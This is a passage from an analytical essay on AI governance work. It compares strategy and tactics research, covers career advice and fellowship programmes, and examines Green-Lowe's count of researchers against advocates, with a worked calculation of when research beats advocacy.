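But "low-regret" measures can't avoid strategy altogether. One of the seven areas on the Institute for Progress's list is extending the US lead over China, to gain time and bargaining power. Marsh thought this kind of measure might make a deal less likely. Calling it low-regret assumes an answer to the strategic question of how China would respond.

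### When time is short

Convergence accepted that its argument depended on having time. The more likely human-level AI is to arrive soon, the more sense it makes to act on one's best guess instead of building a strategy from the top down. In 2019 its researchers were too unsure of the timing to act as if time were short, and they thought rushed measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do harm in the long run. This was reasonable then, but by July 2026 the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, according to the employees' statement.

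Short timelines count most against slow research on goals that take a long time to reach. Suppose a treaty would take four years to negotiate and countries will need it in five. A two-year study of whether the treaty is a good idea would finish a year too late for negotiations to start. A two-month study would still be worth doing, since it would take little time and might prevent a serious mistake. The two-year study would also make sense if countries did not need the treaty for 15 years.

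Aird used similar reasoning to decide what should start first. He thought companies could change their practices fairly quickly once the danger was obvious, while a treaty needs years of preparation that extra people can't do much to shorten. He was less hopeful about a treaty than about work with companies, but he still wanted a few people to start on one immediately. If the prospects looked worse in four years, they could stop. Their effort would have been wasted, but starting would still have been the right decision at the time.

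## Choosing projects and dividing staff

Clarke and Muehlhauser both steered newcomers away from the biggest questions in strategy research, though ambitious newcomers may think they should start with strategy because it sets the goals for everyone else.

### Where a newcomer can start

Clarke prefers narrow questions, which leave junior researchers plenty to do in strategy as well as tactics. In *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, he also gave reasons to do tactics research before anyone has shown that its goal is a priority. The researcher learns something, gains career capital (skills, contacts and a reputation) and helps build an academic field. Someone could therefore study how to audit AI companies while still unsure how much good auditing would do.

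Clarke made a similar case for policy work. He did not want the field to wait until "AI crunch time" to start learning how to develop policy. Muehlhauser had used that term for a period of 1 to 20 years in which people might make the most important decisions about transformative AI. Clarke noted that policy work involves less solitary thinking than research and more meetings, for example to find out who has authority over a policy and what they care about.

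Muehlhauser was more discouraging about strategy research. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* he wrote that the results have to be correct, convincing to others and thorough enough to act on, which is very hard to achieve. He advised most people to prepare first by studying many relevant topics, discussing them in depth with veterans of the field, and working in government or a leading AI company, ideally both. Alternatively, they could answer a narrow question that someone with more of this experience had identified as useful, even without fully understanding why it mattered.

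The second route is much quicker, but it relies on the veteran's judgement about which questions matter, and Muehlhauser had found that veterans disagreed about the basics. For the first route, he suggested spending many years building credibility in order to be influential once the right goals were clearer. He guessed that crunch time, if it came before 2100, would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. AI companies now think they may be close to automating their own research, so a plan that needs ten years of promotions to work is riskier than it was in 2021.

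Akash, a supervisor on the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, gave more practical advice in *Advice to junior AI governance researchers*. Many projects fail because someone picks an interesting topic, spends months writing 20 to 50 pages, and then finds that nobody can use them. Akash recommended deciding early whose actions the work should affect and sending a one- or two-page outline to about ten people before going further. A proposal to "figure out what to do about open-source risks" is too vague, and junior researchers often overestimate their chances with questions like this.

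Akash allowed two exceptions. Sometimes the researcher is the audience, because the expertise will be useful later. Research can also be for an audience that doesn't exist yet, such as officials in a future crisis. They might have only a few weeks to find a plan, so somebody has to work on one beforehand.

### Value outside the paper

Both exceptions fit a model of research that Dafoe described in a September 2020 essay. In his "asset-decision model", research creates assets that a chief executive, general, head of state or other decision-maker later draws on when making an important decision. These assets include technical solutions and strategic insights, but also competent advisers whom the decision-maker already trusts.

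Under the product model, the value of research lies only in its written answers. Dafoe thought this was right for fields like vaccine research, where the problem is well defined and everyone can foresee how the final product will be used. In AI governance he preferred the field-building model, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of research comes from assets other than the paper. Research brings in experts from other disciplines, makes researchers more competent and gives authority to people who have thought carefully about long-term risks. It also widens the network and gives junior people training and a route into jobs.

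Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He expected any detailed plan written many years in advance to fail, because it would depend on too many unknown facts about technology and politics. But he thought the planners would learn a lot that they could adapt later. He compared this with nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee an arms race. The outcome of the attempts at international control in 1945 and 1946 depended on espionage, the technical details of making the bombs, and the characters of the people involved. Experts could help only if they could adjust their ideas to these details and had access to the people in charge.

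80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research*, a current guide from a career advice organisation, gives an example of research that proved useful in this way. CSET began working on AI policy in 2019, when few policymakers were interested, and studied subjects such as export controls. When the government later needed expertise, CSET's researchers testified to Congress and its founding director became an adviser to the president. This shows that research can put people in influential positions, but not that policy would have been worse without them.

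The 80% figure is a rough guess for which Dafoe gave no calculation. He ran an institute that trained researchers, so he had a reason to find the training valuable. He also made the estimate when the important decisions looked further away, and experience is worth less if those decisions come before the researcher is in a position to use it. The figure doesn't justify careless papers either. Dafoe thought that trying to write good ones might still be the best way to get the other benefits, much as governments award science grants on merit while hoping for trained workers and new businesses.

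### What career guides did with the distinction

The guide to AI strategy careers from AI Safety Fundamentals, the team behind a set of BlueDot Impact courses, refers readers to Clarke's overview but simplifies it. In the guide, "strategy and tactics researchers" work out the high-level goals, and policy developers turn those goals into detailed proposals. The guide leaves out Clarke's separate step of finding a plan.

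The guide's list of eight approaches to strategy research suggests why. One approach is examining whether a proposal is feasible, for example whether the AI industry could regulate itself without breaking antitrust law. Clarke used almost the same question as an example of tactics. The guide says in a footnote that feasibility work can look like tactics research, but counts it as strategy because it is important to strategy and the same people often do both. It quotes an expert's estimate that fewer than 20 people in total worked full-time on big-picture AI strategy at organisations with more than one person. Separate careers in strategy and tactics would make little sense in such a small field.

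The guide repeats Muehlhauser's advice and adds that a literature review is an easy way to begin. It also says that under half of AI strategy researchers seem to have PhDs. It warns that its advice rests mostly on one person's reading of scattered sources and informal conversations.

80,000 Hours uses the word "strategy" differently from Clarke. Its "strategy and feasibility" research covers which policies are achievable, what coalitions could pass them and how governments would enforce them, which is close to what Clarke called tactics. 80,000 Hours puts research on which policies would reduce the largest risks under "policy development", and it lists forecasting, one of Clarke's main examples of strategy, separately.

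The fellowship programme MATS is closer to Clarke. Its *Strategy and Forecasting* describes a track on how the transition to advanced AI will unfold and which actions now would most improve the long run. Its *Policy and Governance* describes one that includes work on concrete mechanisms such as standards, monitoring and enforcement. But some projects in this second track examine how governance could meaningfully reduce catastrophic risk at all, which is a strategic question.

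Other programmes mainly separate research from other work. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* offers a research track and an "applied" track, and GovAI does the same. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, research fellows explore the field for two weeks before choosing a topic with a supervisor. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track* lists past projects such as running a series of events and writing memos for ongoing policy debates. Even this division is loose. GovAI's researchers do their own policy engagement, so GovAI directs people who want to present research to policymakers to the research track.

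MIRI separates strategy research from tactics research in practice, though it doesn't use those terms. *Announcing: MIRI Technical Governance Team Research Fellowship* (Brewer and Barnett, 2025) offered eight weeks of paid work on a project from the team's list, or on one that fellows designed to fit its agenda. Most of the example projects serve a goal that MIRI had already chosen, an international halt to AI development. Fellows might study how to detect AI training on monitored chips, or which confidence-building measures helped rival countries reach earlier arms agreements. This is very close to Muehlhauser's second route. Someone who doubts that a halt would be good could still learn a lot, but they would be helping to plan for one.

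*Don't Say "I Want to Work In AI Policy"* (henryj, 2025) describes a pipeline from ideas to enforcement instead of separating strategy research from tactics research. It tells readers to find out which part suits them, perhaps by spending an hour on the work a job involves to see whether they hate it. Research needs deep knowledge and a taste for detail, while advocacy needs political skill and the ability to build relationships. 80,000 Hours suggests a longer test for would-be researchers, in which they publish some analysis, ask for feedback, and stop putting much more time into solo research if they get no encouragement after about a month.

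This is reasonable advice for choosing a job, since strategy and tactics researchers need similar skills. The difference matters more when choosing a question.

### Counting researchers and advocates

The field as a whole also has to decide how many people should do each kind of work. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy (CAIP), argued that the field had far too many researchers. In May 2025 he estimated that the United States had 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to 1.

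Green-Lowe went through organisations' public websites and some LinkedIn profiles, and sorted people by job title. He counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and communications directors and government relations associates as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did. He left out government employees, most students, professors without a link to a policy or advocacy group, and everyone working on technical alignment or field-building. He did not publish the list, partly because some organisations prefer to avoid publicity, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason.

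He left out the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which mostly forecasts AI progress. Counting them as researchers would raise the ratio of researchers to advocates to about 4 to 1. He also left out CAIP's own ten people because they would probably soon need jobs in other fields. Counting all ten as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1 to 1.

Many researchers also talk to officials. Green-Lowe supposed that all 200 or so spent 10% of their time on advocacy and were half as effective at it as professionals. This takes the equivalent of 20 people away from research and adds 10 to advocacy, so researchers would still outnumber advocates by roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8 to 1. Both figures are guesses, but he called them somewhat generous.

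He had a stake in the result. Most of the large AI safety funders had turned CAIP down, and he was arguing that more of the field's resources should go to work like CAIP's. CAIP has since closed for lack of money. His stake is a reason to check his argument carefully, but a count of job titles is hard to bias by a factor of three.

### The ladder

Green-Lowe ranked work by how far it is from changing AI companies' incentives. His levels roughly correspond to Clarke's stages, in reverse order.

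| Level | Work | Nearest stage in Clarke's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Passing and enforcing rules, mostly inside government | Adoption and implementation |
| 1 | Persuading legislators and officials | Advocacy |
| 2 | Drafting laws, treaties or standards; polling and legal surveys | Policy development |
| 3 | Suggesting policy ideas, or commenting on other people's | Mostly tactics research |
| 4 | Forecasts, overviews of risks, abstract policy questions | Mostly strategy research |

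For example, inventing the idea of monitoring computing power is level 3, writing a bill to require it is level 2, and taking the bill to Congress is level 1. If nobody does the later steps, the idea has no effect. Green-Lowe thought this was happening to a lot of good research. He reported that in December 2024 at least five congressional offices were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, which took no new research to explain.

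He argued that each level should have fewer people than the one it supports. A building site with 1,000 workers should have a full-time surveyor, because a better layout helps all of them, but two friends building a house should both be building. Because there were only about 60 advocates, he wanted perhaps 10% or 20% of the field to draft policies, and doubted that anyone should comment on those policies full-time. He said that researchers who couldn't become advocates should move their next paper down a level, and that after four weeks of work on a paper, they should spend another eight hours getting it to someone with the power to act on it.

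### How much research would have to help

Green-Lowe did not work out how useful an extra researcher would have to be to justify the existing division of staff. The following calculation is not his, but it uses his count. Suppose research has value only because it makes advocates more effective. Total impact is then the number of advocates, A, times the effectiveness of each one, e, which depends on the number of researchers, R:

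impact = A × e(R).

Moving one person from research to advocacy changes this to (A + 1) × e(R − 1). The move increases impact if

e(R)/e(R − 1) < 1 + 1/A = 1 + 1/55.75 ≈ 1.018.

So the researcher should switch unless their research makes every advocate more than about 1.8% more effective. Nobody has measured this, but one person is only about 0.5% of the research staff, so 0.5% more research would have to make advocacy 1.8% more effective. That is hard to believe in a field that already has 200 researchers, so if the model is right, Green-Lowe probably is too.

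The model assumes that advocates already know what to ask for. Suppose instead that the policy they are promoting has a 60% chance of doing good and a 40% chance of doing equal harm. Its expected value is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the full benefit. A researcher who helps them choose better, raising the chance of good to 60.2%, increases the expected value to 0.204. This 2% improvement is enough to justify staying in research. If the policy already had a 95% chance of doing good, the researcher would have to raise that chance by about 0.8 percentage points, four times as much.

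Green-Lowe's view was closer to the second case. He thought AI companies should have to check with someone else, such as an auditor or a regulator, before releasing their most expensive models. He considered this clearly better than having almost no rules, and thought people could disagree about the details without delaying it. Someone who is still unsure which rules would help has much more reason to fund research, so the disagreement about staffing is partly the old disagreement about strategy.

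The calculation also leaves out research that reaches officials without an advocate, as CSET's testimony did, and everything Dafoe counted as field-building. Green-Lowe accepted that research brings credibility and contacts, but thought another advocate would be worth more. The model also assumes that a researcher who switches to advocacy will be as good as the existing advocates, though Green-Lowe himself thought the best advocates were usually extroverts, unlike most researchers. A former CAIP employee reported that people familiar with the group thought its biggest mistake was probably hiring too quickly, which left staff in roles that didn't suit them. Moving researchers into advocacy quickly could repeat that mistake.

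### Replies and a second review

In an online discussion of Green-Lowe's argument, one commenter pointed to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of rapid AI progress, which the US vice president had read. Most of the work on it was research, which the commenter thought was essential to its success. The commenter also argued that good research could win over eminent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, who has more influence than a large number of advocates. Another participant replied that the scenario itself was advocacy, with the research on secondary pages for readers who wanted it, and that most research in the field came with no comparable advocacy. The participant added that the tenth famous scientist to support a policy makes far less difference than the first.

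Another commenter took a middle position, arguing that years of research had prepared the scenario's writers to answer questions from congressional staff, such as why developers can't simply program in the goals they want. With the scenario finished, the commenter thought, they would do more good by meeting the 100 to 1,000 most important people than by doing more research. This is a better argument for moving experienced researchers into advocacy than for recruiting fewer researchers.

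A review commissioned by Rethink Priorities also found that advocacy was neglected. It surveyed 34 areas and 77 organisations, and quick estimates put funding for implementing safety ideas at less than 10% of funding for research. Michael Dickens, who carried out the review, recommended talking to policymakers about existential risk and writing legislation to reduce it. Dickens argued that research works best when there is plenty of time, and that building consensus for 10 or 20 years before anyone advocates a policy would probably take too long.

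This supports Green-Lowe less than it seems to. Dickens studied only two areas in depth, advocacy on existential risk and the effects of AI on animals, and chose the first partly because it already looked neglected, based in part on Green-Lowe's count. Dickens had no background in policy and spent little time on which policies to promote, on the grounds that many different ones could help. The review therefore relies on Green-Lowe's most important assumption without testing it.

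More recently, when GovAI invited applications for a fellowship in summer 2027, it listed policy engagement professionals, operations and communications staff, and research and programme managers among the field's most sought-after staff. It also said there was more important work than organisations to do it, and offered would-be founders a year's salary and $150,000 to start new ones. Employers do seem to want more people outside research, but many of those jobs are not in advocacy.
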